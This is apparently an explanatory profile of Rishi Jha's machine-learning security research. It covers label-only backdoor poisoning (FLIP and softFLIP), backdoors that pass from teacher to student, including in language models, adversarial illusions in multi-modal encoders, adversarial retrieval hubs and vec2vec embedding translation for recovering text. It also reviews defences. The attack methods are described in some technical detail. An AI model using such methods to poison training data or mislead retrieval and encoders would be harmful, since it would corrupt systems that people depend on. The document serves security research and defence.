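# Rishi Jha: machine-learning security research from the University of Washington to Cornell Tech

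## Who is Rishi Jha, and what research did he do at the University of Washington?

Rishi Jha is a computer security researcher and a doctoral student at Cornell University. Most of Jha's papers are about attacking machine-learning systems by corrupting the data a model learns from, disguising its inputs, or taking over groups of AI agents. The first of these papers, *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, came out of the University of Washington. In it, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed that an attacker who can change only the labels in a training set can still plant a hidden fault in the model that learns from it.

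Jha holds a bachelor's degree in computer science and mathematics and a master's in computer science, both from Washington, according to Microsoft's *Rishi Jha*, a profile from a 2025 research internship. Sewoong Oh, a professor at Washington's Paul G. Allen School, works on privacy and on statistical methods that tolerate corrupted data, and had already co-written one of the stronger defences against the kind of attack Jha went on to study. Jha's adviser at Cornell is Vitaly Shmatikov, a security and privacy researcher who had been publishing on hidden faults in models for years (the 2023 paper cites four of Shmatikov's papers), so Jha's subject changed little with the move. Jha was at Cornell by December 2023, when Jha and colleagues presented the label-poisoning work at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and the slides listed Cornell as Jha's affiliation. Jha's first project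 there was on "adversarial illusions", slightly altered images and sounds that mislead AI systems. Jha has also held a fellowship from the Digital Life Initiative, a Cornell Tech programme on technology and society. In 2025 Microsoft listed Jha as a second-year PhD student.

### Two papers before the security work

Jha's earliest paper has nothing to do with attacks. It concerns embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, image or sound in such a way that similar meanings lie close together, and the model that turns an input into an embedding is an encoder. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

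$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated.

In *On Geodesic Distances and Contextual Embedding Compression for Text Classification* (2021), Jha and Kai Mihata tried to shrink the embeddings from BERT, a widely used text encoder, for devices with little memory. The standard tool for this is principal component analysis, which keeps the straight-line directions along which the data vary most. They combined it with Isomap, which links each point to its nearest neighbours and measures distance along the links, much like measuring distance by road instead of in a straight line. On one dataset, embeddings a twelfth of the original size came within 0.1% of the full-size ones at classifying text. The advantage over purely linear compression was largest on tasks that depend on syntax. Jha pins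 the code on GitHub next to the code for the later security papers, which confirms that he is the same person.

In a 2022 paper, Dimitrios Gklezakos, Rishi Jha and Rajesh Rao described a system that generates a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, from a single image. This is very probably the same Jha, because Gklezakos and Rao worked at the University of Washington. The dblp bibliography page for *Rishi D. Jha* starts in 2023, so it neither confirms this nor rules it out.

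### A backdoor without a doctored image

A threat model describes what an attacker knows, can change and wants. In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants a model that behaves normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. The classic method is to paste the trigger onto some training images and relabel them as the attacker's target class. A model trained on these images learns to predict the target class when the trigger appears. This method requires control over images as well as labels, so collecting one's own images can protect against it.

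Jha and colleagues (Jha and Jonathan Hayase contributed equally) asked whether the attacker could succeed by changing only the labels, not the images. They considered two situations. One is crowd-sourcing, where a group of colluding workers could submit bad labels without attracting much notice. Anonymous workers on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled the more than 14 million images of ImageNet. The other is knowledge distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher" model, so a stranger who supplies the teacher is in effect writing the student's labels.

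Earlier label-only backdoors worked on images with several labels each, and their trigger was a combination of objects already present in some of the images. Here the attacker is given an arbitrary trigger in advance, and no image in the victim's training set contains it, so it isn't obvious that the attack should be possible.

Two numbers measure the attack's success. Clean test accuracy is the share of normal test images that the model classifies correctly. Poison test accuracy is the share of triggered test images to which the model gives the attacker's label. The attacker wants both to be high, since a visible drop in clean accuracy could lead someone to inspect the model. But each extra wrong label strengthens the backdoor and slightly lowers clean accuracy.

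### How FLIP chooses the labels

The attacker wants the labelling of the training set whose trained model scores best on a weighted sum of the two accuracies. Testing each labelling requires a full training run, and there are far too many to try. Jha and his colleagues first tried a mathematical shortcut called the neural tangent kernel, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of classes, so they could apply it only to problems with two classes. They succeeded with trajectory matching, a technique from research on shrinking datasets. Instead of predicting where training will end, the attacker chooses labels that make training follow the path of a model that already has the backdoor. They called the method FLIP, for "Flipping Labels to Inject Poison".

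Their main example uses CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The attacker wants the model to classify trucks with faint stripes as "deer". The stripes change each pixel by at most 6 on a scale of 255.

The attacker first trains an ordinary backdoored model, the expert, on the clean photographs plus 5,000 images of striped trucks labelled "deer", and saves its parameters at intervals. The attacker uses this model only as something to imitate and never gives it to the victim.

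Next come soft labels, which spread probability over the classes (say 70% truck and 30% deer) and which an optimiser can therefore adjust smoothly. The algorithm picks a saved checkpoint $\theta_k$ and takes two separate training steps from it. One step uses the expert's own batch, striped trucks included, and leads to $\theta_{k+1}$. The other uses the same batch with the stripes removed and the current soft labels in place of the original ones, and leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. The algorithm then adjusts the soft labels to reduce

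$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{param}} = \frac{\|\theta_{k+1} - \phi_{k+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+1} - \theta_k\|^2}.$$

The loss is low when the labels make clean images move the model's parameters to nearly the same point the doctored images would have. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a step that leaves the parameters unchanged. The denominator keeps the much larger updates early in training from dominating. If the loss were 0 at every step, training on clean images with these labels would reproduce the backdoored expert exactly. That never happens, so the attack relies on small mismatches not compounding over a whole training run.

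A crowd worker can't submit a fractional label such as "30% deer", so the last step rounds each label to a single class. For each image, the algorithm subtracts the true class's score from the highest score among the wrong classes, then ranks the images by the difference. The attacker flips the labels of the top $m$ images, each to its highest-scoring wrong class. The algorithm can flip images of any class, but when Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, counted a set of 1,500 flips for this example, 1,297 were on truck images and 1,209 carried the label "deer".

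### What the attack achieved

When Jha and colleagues flipped 1,000 of the 50,000 labels, they measured a poison accuracy of 99.4%, while clean accuracy fell from about 92.4% to 90.7%. With 500 flips, poison accuracy was still 87.2%. Flipping 1,000 truck labels to "deer" at random gave only 16.2%, and choosing the trucks whose pixels best matched the stripes gave 17.9%. These simpler methods needed 5,000 flips to reach about 95%, which lowered clean accuracy to roughly 83%. The attack's strength therefore comes almost entirely from which images it picks, and it does not simply pick images that look like the trigger.

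The headline figure is close to the best case, however. The table gives the spread across the paper's datasets, models and triggers.

| Data and model | Trigger | Clean accuracy, 0 → 1,500 flips | Poison accuracy, 500 flips | Poison accuracy, 1,500 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | stripes | 92.4% → 89.9% | 87.2% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | patches in four corners | 92.5% → 89.9% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
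| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | three recoloured pixels | 92.6% → 88.9% | 10.8% | 29.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | stripes | 94.1% → 92.2% | 49.0% | 82.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | stripes | 93.0% → 90.4% | 21.4% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | stripes | 79.0% → 76.6% | 45.4% | 95.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | stripes | 61.6% → 60.9% | 56.0% | 57.0% |

The attack mostly fails with the three-pixel trigger, reaching a success rate of only 21.2% with 1,000 flipped labels. On Tiny-ImageNet, where the attack tries to get tarantulas classified as alligators, tripling the number of flips raises the success rate by only one percentage point. Each class has only 500 images, so perhaps the attack runs out of useful labels to flip, though Jha and his coauthors did not test this.

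The attacker needs to know surprisingly little about the model. Labels designed with a ResNet-32 expert model had a 98.0% success rate against a ResNet-18, higher than labels designed for the ResNet-18 itself. The rate fell to about 40% against a large pre-trained vision transformer with only its last layer retrained. Using one expert model worked nearly as well as using the fifty in the main experiments, and the estimated minimum computing time was just under an hour on one graphics processor.

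Knowledge of the training images matters much more. With 1,500 flips, an attacker who had seen 80% of the images reached 98.5%, compared with 74.1% for one who had seen 40% and 21.8% for one who had seen 20%. The paper describes this as graceful degradation, which seems generous at the low end because randomly flipping 1,500 truck labels reached 23.0%. This is probably the most important limitation for a crowd-sourcing attack. A few workers who each see a small part of the dataset could not run FLIP as the paper describes it, but a company that labels the whole dataset could.

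Jha and colleagues do not fully explain why the attack works, but they observed a pattern in training. For roughly the first 200 batches, the update that the optimised labels produce points in the same direction as an ordinary clean update, as measured by cosine similarity. It then turns abruptly towards the expert's backdoored update. Because the flips carry over between architectures but depend on the data, the researchers suspect an intrinsic relationship between certain images and the trigger, though they did not identify it.

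### Defences

In the appendix to the 2023 paper, Jha and his co-authors tested three existing defences against FLIP on CIFAR-10, using trucks and deer. All three search for planted examples in the internal representations of a model trained on the poisoned data. With 1,000 flipped labels, two of them, one using clustering and one using principal components, left poison accuracy above 96% on the striped trucks. The third, SPECTRE, cut it to 1.3%. Hayase and Oh had published SPECTRE with two colleagues in 2021, and the 2023 paper recommends it to practitioners.

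Dey and Islam reproduced both the attack and the defence in October 2026 and looked at what the defence costs. To stop FLIP on trucks and deer, SPECTRE deletes 20% of every class, or 10,000 images, most of them perfectly good. On a harder pair, dogs that should come out as cats, the same budget still leaves poison accuracy at 51.3%. (A clean model already takes about 6% of triggered dogs for cats, so the floor there isn't zero.)

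They argue that the older defences fail by relying on the poisoned model's own representations. Training on the poisoned labels shifts those representations to fit the labels, so an image with a flipped label no longer stands out. To check this, they tested whether each image's label disagreed with those of its nearest neighbours, and changed only the encoder used to find the neighbours. They scored each encoder by the chance that a flipped label ranks as more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. For dogs and cats, the poisoned model's representations scored 0.546, while DINOv2, a public image encoder trained without the labels, scored 0.967. The same network as the poisoned model scored 0.995 when trained on clean labels, so the low score isn't due to the type of network.

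One audit that needs little compute averages the DINOv2 embeddings of each class and deletes any image that fits another class's average clearly better than its own. On trucks and deer, this removed 2,981 images and left poison accuracy at 0.2%, with clean accuracy of 92.2% compared with 90.9% for SPECTRE. On dogs and cats, poison accuracy was still 24.3%, so the defence was only partial.

An attacker who knows about the audit can choose flips that evade it, and in that test the audit caught only 1.4% of them. But restricting the attack to inconspicuous flips also weakened the backdoor, and poison accuracy after the clean-up was between about 14% and 24%, whichever audit the attacker was evading. Dey and Islam did not test a stronger attacker who redoes the whole optimisation with the audit in mind. They also used only one dataset, and its images closely resemble the web photographs DINOv2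 was trained on, so the results might not hold for other images, such as medical scans.

Other researchers want guarantees instead of detection. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) derived a way to prove, for sufficiently wide networks, that a given prediction would stay the same if a given number of training labels were flipped. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) extended exact worst-case analysis to ensembles, in which many networks each train on a separate part of the data. Unlike any detector, such a certificate is guaranteed to hold against every choice of that many flips, including FLIP's.

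Attacks have also advanced. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker choose the trigger, and uses a generative model to find features already present in the images that would work well as one. The attack lowers clean accuracy by less than 1% and resists most existing defences. It solves an easier problem than FLIP, which has to work with whatever trigger it is given. But real attackers can often choose the trigger, and when they can, the 2025 method looks more worrying than FLIP.

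### Backdoors that pass from teacher to student

In 2023 many researchers regarded distillation as a defence against backdoors in its own right, and a baseline experiment by Jha and colleagues shows why. They trained a teacher model with a conventional backdoor that worked on 99.9% of triggered images, then distilled it into a student model using only clean images. This effectively removed the backdoor, and the student gave the attacker's label on only 0.2% of triggered images.

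Their variant for this setting, softFLIP, leaves out the rounding step because a teacher's outputs are already soft labels. It blends each optimised label with the true one, and the proportions control how conspicuous the attack is. With none of the true label mixed in, a ResNet-18 student reached 98.7% poison accuracy and 93.0% clean accuracy. When the true label made up 80% of the blend, poison accuracy was 86.1% and clean accuracy was 93.7%, within half a percentage point of a clean model's. However, the students trained directly on the optimised labels. An attacker would have to distribute a teacher network that produces such labels when other people run it on their own images, and the experiment did not include one.

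*BackWeak* (2025) partly fills this gap. It reports that gently fine-tuning a clean teacher on a faint trigger is enough to give it a backdoor that transfers to many kinds of student, on CIFAR-10 and on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. The 0.2% figure therefore describes one conventional teacher, not distillation in general. *BackWeak* also suggests that some rival methods use triggers so disruptive that they may fool almost any model, backdoored or not. FLIP's stripes do not have this problem, since a CIFAR-10 model trained on clean labels classifies only about 0.1% of striped trucks as deer.

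*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) claims that artificial triggers are "inevitably erased" when the student sees only clean data, and that a backdoor survives only if its trigger already occurs naturally in that data. As a general claim, this is hard to reconcile with softFLIP, whose stripes appear in none of the student's images. It may still hold for attackers who cannot tailor labels to the exact images the student will use.

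Language models show a similar pattern. According to *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), existing backdoors do not reliably transfer from a teacher to a student, but one designed for distillation does. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) tested distillation text that itself contains triggered prompts, so the student could learn the backdoor from the text alone. Google's Gemma teachers responded to the trigger anywhere in an instruction. Their students responded only when it came at the end, as did students trained on the same data without a teacher.

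## How can a slightly altered image or sound mislead many AI systems at once?

Adversarial illusions, Jha's first project at Cornell, alter a trained model's inputs and leave the model itself unchanged, whereas FLIP plants a fault during training. The attacker changes an image or sound just enough for its embedding to match an unrelated target. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2024) showed that such inputs could mislead classifiers, search tools and generators of text and pictures, even if the attacker did not know which would receive them.

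The team first posted the paper in August 2023. Tingwei Zhang and Jha made comparable contributions. Zhang is also a doctoral student of Shmatikov's and was in the third year at Cornell Tech in autumn 2025, according to UMass Amherst's *UMass AI&Sec Fall '25 Seminar* (2025). Eugene Bagdasaryan took a PhD at Cornell Tech and joined the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2024. In UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian Wins Distinguished Paper Award at 2024 USENIX Security Symposium* (the university spells the name differently), Bagdasaryan recalls that Shmatikov suggested a link to the surrealist René Magritte, who set images against words in his art. The team used a Magritte quotation as an attack input.

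The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference. The conference accepted 417 papers and gave the award to 18 of them, according to its programme chairs (Balzarotti and Xu, 2024, *Opening Remarks and Awards*).

### One space for images, sounds and text

A multi-modal encoder places several kinds of input in the same embedding space. Meta's ImageBind covers six kinds, including images, text, sound and thermal images, and AudioCLIP covers three. Developers train such encoders on matched pairs, such as a photograph of a car and the caption "Cars". Training pulls the embeddings of matched pairs together and pushes those of unmatched pairs apart, so a picture of a dog, the word "dog" and a recording of barking should all end up close together.

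Developers can then build many applications on the same embeddings. A classifier can compare an image's embedding with those of candidate labels and choose the closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no training on those labels. A search tool can rank items by their closeness to a query. Generators can turn an embedding into a new picture or a written description.

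These applications work from the embedding, not the original file. If a photograph of a wolf has the embedding of a sheep, they will all tend to treat it as a sheep. The attacker only has to fool the encoder, so the same illusion may also work on applications built later. The attacker can even target a kind of input that the application doesn't accept. For example, a sound altered to have the embedding of a written phrase can steer a program that takes only sounds.

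### How an attacker makes an illusion

Let $x$ be the original image, $y_t$ the target text and $\delta$ the change to the image. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; 1-\cos\big(\theta_{\text{image}}(x+\delta),\ \theta_{\text{text}}(y_t)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon,$$

where each $\theta$ is the encoder for one kind of input. The constraint means that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$.

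The attacker's method depends on their access to the encoder. With a full copy, the attacker can calculate which way to nudge every pixel to raise the similarity, take a small step, trim any change that exceeds the limit, and repeat. Zhang and colleagues repeated these steps 7,500 times per input. An attacker without the encoder can run the same procedure on a public substitute, called a surrogate, and hope that the result also works on the target. An attacker who can only submit inputs and see their embeddings can try random changes and keep those that raise the similarity. A hybrid method starts from an illusion made on a surrogate and improves it through queries.

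The attack works almost perfectly when the attacker has full access to ImageBind. The researchers took 100 photographs from ImageNet and gave each one a random target label. Unaltered photographs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.29 with their correct labels, and the classifier chose the correct label 67% of the time. Changing pixel values by at most 1/255 of their range raised the similarity between a photograph and its incorrect target label to 0.57, and the classifier chose that label 93% of the time. At 16/255, a common limit in this research, the similarity was 0.96 and the attack succeeded 100% of the time.

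Genuine pairs score only 0.29 in similarity, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, so even a good match between a picture and its caption is loose. At 0.96 the angle is about 17 degrees. An attacker who optimises directly for closeness can therefore easily beat matches that arose from ordinary training.

Audio illusions also worked. On ImageBind, they succeeded 100% of the time in classification and 99% in retrieval, but only 13% and 1% with the smallest changes tested. In one demonstration, the team gradually altered a recording of a barking dog to bring it closer to the text "A classical concert", and the applications' interpretation of the sound shifted accordingly.

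Generation was harder to attack. When BindDiffusion, a public image generator, drew pictures from the illusions' embeddings, the attacker's label was a separate classifier's top prediction for 64% of them. By comparison, only 42% of pictures drawn from unaltered images were recognisable as the right thing. For text, the team aligned thermal images with the phrase "A criminal with a gun". GPT-4o classified about two thirds of the resulting descriptions as mentioning something unsafe, compared with none for the originals, though this is a looser test than matching the target phrase. Zhang and colleagues expected better generators to make the attack stronger, which is plausible, but they had none to test.

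### Attacks without the encoder

Transfer depends heavily on whether the models have similar architectures. Illusions made on the vision-transformer version of OpenCLIP, a public image and text encoder, fooled ImageBind, which builds on the same design, every time. Illusions also transferred between AudioCLIP and the ResNet version of OpenCLIP, with success rates of 88% and 92%. Between the transformer and ResNet families, the success rate was 0% or 1%.

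Optimising one illusion against both versions of OpenCLIP closed most of this gap, with 100% success on ImageBind and 90% on AudioCLIP. The team's slides give an average of 97.5% over four victims, but two of those were the surrogates used to make the illusions. The AudioCLIP figure also comes from a partly trained checkpoint that was still close to the original CLIP, and illusions did not transfer to the finished version. The experiments therefore show strong transfer between related models but provide little evidence about transfer to unrelated ones.

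Amazon's Titan, a commercial encoder whose design is secret, is the model in the paper that an attacker would know least about. Illusions made on surrogates transferred directly to it only 3% of the time. Using queries alone raised the success rate to 30%, and the hybrid attack reached 42% with about 18,000 queries per image. At Amazon's price at the time, those queries cost roughly a dollar per image, which is cheap for an attacker who can choose among many images, even at that success rate. The test covered 50 images, so the hybrid attack succeeded on six more than queries alone.

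Most of the other tests used random subsets of 100 items, and the encoders date from 2023 or earlier. The results on ImageBind are close enough to perfect that sample size doesn't matter much, but they can't show how vulnerable today's encoders are.

### Can a defender clean the input?

JPEG compression discards fine detail that people barely notice, which removes much of the attacker's change. Compressing images before they reach the encoder cut the attack's success at classification from 100% to 5% on ImageBind, and to 27% on AudioCLIP. But Zhang and colleagues then included a smooth approximation of JPEG in their optimisation, and success against the protected encoders rose back to 88% and 94%.

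The same JPEG-resistant illusions weakened a second defence, which compares an input's embedding with those of blurred, flipped or otherwise altered copies. On ImageBind, the average similarity was 0.88 for ordinary images and 0.37 for standard illusions, which made the standard illusions easy to detect. The JPEG-resistant illusions averaged 0.78, and their range overlapped with that of ordinary images.

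The researchers were also sceptical of guaranteeing that all inputs within some distance of each other get similar embeddings. They showed that a large change in pixel values can leave a picture's meaning intact, while a smaller one can turn it into a picture of something else, so no single distance is right. This is a good argument against a perfect guarantee, but a guarantee covering changes up to 16/255 would in principle still rule out most of the illusions they measured, although attackers could respond with larger changes. They knew of no multi-modal encoder with such a guarantee.

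*Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, November 2025), from a group at Lund University with an adviser from Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger way to clean images. The defence passes each image through a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses an image and rebuilds it with some randomness. It makes ten rebuilt copies, runs the application on each, and takes a majority vote. On the released ImageBind illusions, it cut the image-generation attack's success rate from 62% to 0% by the classifier's first guess, and from 90% to 2% by its top five.

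Plain JPEG compression had the same effect on the attacker's target in their tests, but voting across ten rebuilt copies was better at recovering the right answer. With the vote, the correct label came first 43% of the time, about the same as for unaltered images with no defence (42%). The figure was 25% with JPEG and 22% with a single rebuilt copy, so the vote accounts for much of the improvement.

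Akbarian and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the autoencoder and optimises through it. No attempt succeeded within 3,000 steps, and most ended with a similarity to the target below 0.19, whereas attacks on the unprotected encoder usually passed 0.8 in under 1,000 steps. This is encouraging, but it is too early to call the defence secure against a determined attacker. The test covered only one kind of attack, with less than half the steps of the original. The group attributes the failure partly to disrupted gradients, the signals an attacker uses to decide how to change each pixel. Zhang and colleagues got past JPEG by substituting a smoother approximation, and the Lund group reports no comparable attempt on the autoencoder. Elsewhere in the paper, they assume that the attacker *cannot* optimise through it.

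### One image for thousands of searches

An illusion matches one target. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) followed up by testing whether a single item could match thousands of unrelated queries. They deliberately made hubs, which are points that lie unusually close to a great many others. Hubs occur naturally in spaces with many dimensions, and in a search system they keep turning up where they don't belong. Fnu Suya, at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, had earlier co-written work on hybrid attacks that the illusions paper cites. The other coauthors were Jha, Shmatikov and Collin Zhang, who later worked with Jha on translating text embeddings.

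The attacker starts with any image, say an advertisement, and a sample $Q$ of likely queries. The target is the average direction of the sample's embeddings,

$$c=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{\theta(q)}{\|\theta(q)\|},$$

and the attacker alters the image to bring its embedding as close to $c$ as possible, much as for an illusion. Aiming at one central point is far cheaper than optimising against every query separately.

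The main test used MS COCO, a standard collection, with 5,000 images to search and 25,000 captions as queries. A hub built from 100 random captions, with changes of at most 16/255, became the top result for 21,136 queries, compared with 102 for the most frequent natural hub. The correct image came first for 48.4% of queries before the attack and 10.9% after it. Because one hub can take only one position, the correct image usually dropped by only about one place, and how often it appeared in the top ten barely changed.

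The loose match between images and text also explains this result. In ImageBind, an image in this collection has an average similarity of 0.311 to its own captions. The hub's average similarity to captions in general was 0.392, so for a typical query it outscored the right answer.

The attack worked much less well when the query was an image instead of text. Images already lie fairly close to other images, so a hub has to lie even closer to the query to rank first. On ImageBind, it came first for only 5.5% of image queries. It was in the top ten for 87.7%, though the collection held just 200 images. Against a demonstration search system from Pinecone, a vector-database company, a hub made using a public surrogate model came first 7.5% of the time and appeared in the top five 31.7% of the time.

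The attack's success also depends on the surrogate model and the data used to build the hubs. In text-to-image search, a surrogate from the right family gave about 76% success, while one from the wrong family gave almost none. Hubs built from captions of another general video collection still came first for 35.8% of queries, but hubs built from a specialised bird dataset came first for only 4.8%.

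Zhang and colleagues then tested querybank normalisation, an existing remedy for natural hubs. It keeps a bank of typical queries and lowers the score of any item that matches too many of them. The researchers also built hubs for narrower sets of queries, either captions sharing a word or clusters of captions with similar meanings.

| Queries the hub targets | Top result for those queries | With normalisation | Top result for unrelated queries, no defence |
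|---|---|---|---|
| All captions | 85.1% | 0.0% | not applicable |
| Captions sharing one word | 28.6% | 22.9% | 0.2% |
| One cluster of similar captions | 100% | 95.3% | 8.6% |

The defence stops the universal hub but largely misses the narrow ones, because they match few queries in the bank. The 100% figure probably overstates the attack's success, since the team seems to have tested each of these hubs on the captions used to build it. But when the team built cluster hubs from other datasets, the hubs still ranked first for 72% to 97% of matching queries on average. A narrow hub is also better for promoting a product, since it reaches interested people and attracts less attention.

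Even against universal hubs, full protection takes a lot of computation because the operator must recalculate scores whenever someone adds an item. A faster version of the defence left the hub in the top ten for 45.2% of queries, compared with 12.2% for the full version. None of these hubs was designed to evade normalisation, so an attacker who tried might do better.

dblp still listed the hubness paper as a preprint in November 2025, and the paper's May 2026 revision gives no publication venue. Other researchers have since studied hubs in text. In *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) warn that hubs may threaten automatic evaluation metrics as well as search.

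## How much can text embeddings reveal without the model that made them?

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, found that text encoders organise meaning in more similar ways than earlier results on adversarial illusions might suggest, where illusions made on one encoder rarely fooled an encoder of a different design. Their method, vec2vec, translates embeddings from one encoder's space into another's without any matched examples. They then used the translations to extract information about the original texts.

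Jha's coauthors were Shmatikov, Collin Zhang and John X. Morris. Zhang started a PhD at Cornell under Shmatikov in 2023, and in 2024 the three coauthors published a way to work out a language model's hidden prompt from its ordinary outputs. Morris finished a Cornell PhD under Alexander Rush and Shmatikov in 2025, then co-founded Engram, which builds language models that learn an organisation's private knowledge, according to AI Engineer's *Jack Morris*.

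### Recovering text when the encoder is known

Companies store embeddings of their documents, which are lists of numbers, in vector databases so that a search can find texts with similar meanings. Outside providers often run these databases. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that a tool called vec2text can recover short texts from their embeddings, which many people had assumed were safe to share. Vec2text guesses a text, embeds the guess, and repeatedly corrects it using the difference between its embedding and the leaked one. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly (a token is a word or part of one). From hospital notes cut to the same length, with invented patient names, it recovered 89% of full names. It did much worse on longer texts, recovering only 8% exactly when the passages averaged 81 tokens and were embedded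 with an OpenAI encoder.

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results and the weakness on long texts. Newer commercial encoders are vulnerable too. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) ran just five rounds of correction on prompts of 60 to 80 characters. From OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general instructions, ignoring capitalization.

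All these attacks need access to the encoder, because the attacker has to embed each new guess. Jha and colleagues asked what an attacker could do without that access.

### Two versions of the Platonic hypothesis

Suppose an attacker holds a leaked database of vectors $u_i = M_1(d_i)$ but has neither the documents $d_i$ nor any access to the encoder $M_1$, even through queries. The attacker knows only that the documents are text in, say, English. They also have another encoder, $M_2$. Existing inversion tools would work if the attacker could convert each $u_i$ into $M_2(d_i)$, the embedding that $M_2$ would produce for the same document.

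The reason to hope for this comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even across image and language models. Researchers test this by giving two models matched inputs and measuring how similar their representations are.

Jha and colleagues' "Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis" adds that one can find the shared structure from unmatched samples and use it to translate between embedding spaces. It is narrower than the original hypothesis because it covers only networks with the same training objective and the same kind of input.

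The original hypothesis could be true even if the strong one is false. Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*. If embeddings covered a sphere perfectly evenly, any rotation would leave both the distances and the overall distribution unchanged. Two models could then agree on every distance, but unpaired samples would not be enough to determine which rotation aligns them. The usual training objectives for text encoders push embeddings towards such even coverage, so translation without pairs depends on real embeddings staying uneven.

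### How vec2vec works

vec2vec has an input adapter $A$ and an output adapter $B$ for each encoder, with a network $T$ shared between them. To translate from the first encoder to the second, it computes

$$F_1 = B_2 \circ T \circ A_1 .$$

$A_1$ and $T$ map the vector into a shared space, and $B_2$ maps it from there into the second encoder's space. $F_2$ does the reverse. In the main experiments, Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million embeddings from each encoder. The two encoders embedded different passages from the same collection of user questions and Wikipedia answers.

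In adversarial training, networks called discriminators learn to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, while the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. Other discriminators learn to identify which encoder a vector in the shared space came from. Adversarial training stops the translator from producing vectors that no real text would have. But the translator could still pass every discriminator by giving each text a realistic vector that belongs to a different text.

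Three further losses deal with this. The reconstruction loss takes a vector into the shared space and back to its own encoder's space, and penalises any change, so the adapters can't throw information away. The cycle-consistency loss,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|F_2(F_1(x)) - x\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|F_1(F_2(y)) - y\|^2,$$

does the same for a trip to the other encoder and back, which prevents the translator from merging different texts into one vector. A translator could still shuffle the texts on the way out and unshuffle them on the way back. The third loss, vector space preservation, makes this costly by requiring the relations between vectors to survive translation, so that texts with similar meanings stay close together.

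### From GTE to GTR

In one of the harder tests, the researchers translated embeddings from GTE into the space of GTR. The two encoders started from different pre-trained networks, called backbones (BERT for GTE and T5 for GTR). For each translated vector, the researchers sorted 8,192 genuine GTR embeddings by closeness to it and checked where the right one ranked.

| Method | Average similarity to the right match | Right match first | Average rank of the right match |
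|---|---|---|---|
| No translation | 0.04 | 0% | 4,084 |
| Optimal transport | 0.70 | 0% | 3,064 |
| vec2vec | 0.75 | 91% | 2.6 |
| vec2vec without vector space preservation | 0.58 | 0% | 4,197 |
| vec2vec without cycle consistency | 0.50 | 0% | 3,941 |
| vec2vec without discriminators in the shared space | 0.49 | 0% | 3,897 |

Without translation, the ranking was no better than chance. Removing any one of the tested components ruined the result, although Jha and colleagues did not test removing the reconstruction loss. The full method also scored 0% when they skipped tuning its settings.

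Optimal transport, an older family of methods for matching two sets of points, received embeddings of the same texts in both spaces and only had to pair them up. Despite this advantage, it almost never found the right match, even though its similarity of 0.70 was close to vec2vec's 0.75.

The explanation is probably that all of an encoder's embeddings have a large component in common. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, estimates that the average vector accounts for about 30% to 70% of an embedding's length. For embeddings $v_i$ of length 1 with average $\mu$,

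$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\mu, v_i) = \|\mu\| ,$$

so a useless "translator" that gives the same average vector for every text would already score between about 0.3 and 0.7. The optimal-transport baseline outputs weighted averages of target vectors, and it scored 0.70 into GTR from all four of the other main encoders. That is what one would expect if it were returning something close to GTR's average each time. How often the right match comes first is therefore a much better measure than similarity.

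### How universal is the geometry?

The experiments support a weaker claim than the one on the project's website, where Jha and colleagues write that all encoders "learn nearly the same representations", whatever their architecture or training data.

The main test covered five text encoders and all 20 directions between them. Three of the five (GTE, E5 and Stella) have a BERT backbone, and their vectors are so compatible that the right match came first at least 99% of the time without translation. The other 14 directions, between different backbones, are more informative. Untranslated vectors did no better than chance there, while vec2vec put the right match first 82% to 100% of the time, which is a strong result, at least for text like the training data.

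For hospital records, the share of translated embeddings matched correctly ranged from 1% to 100%, depending on the pair of models. The 100% was between GTE and Stella, whose embeddings could be matched without translation, and the best result between models with different backbones was 60%. Translation sometimes reduced accuracy. GTE embeddings were matched to the correct E5 embeddings for 98% of records without translation, but for only 54% with it. Results for tweets were better, at 53% to 100%, though there were only 800 candidates to choose from.

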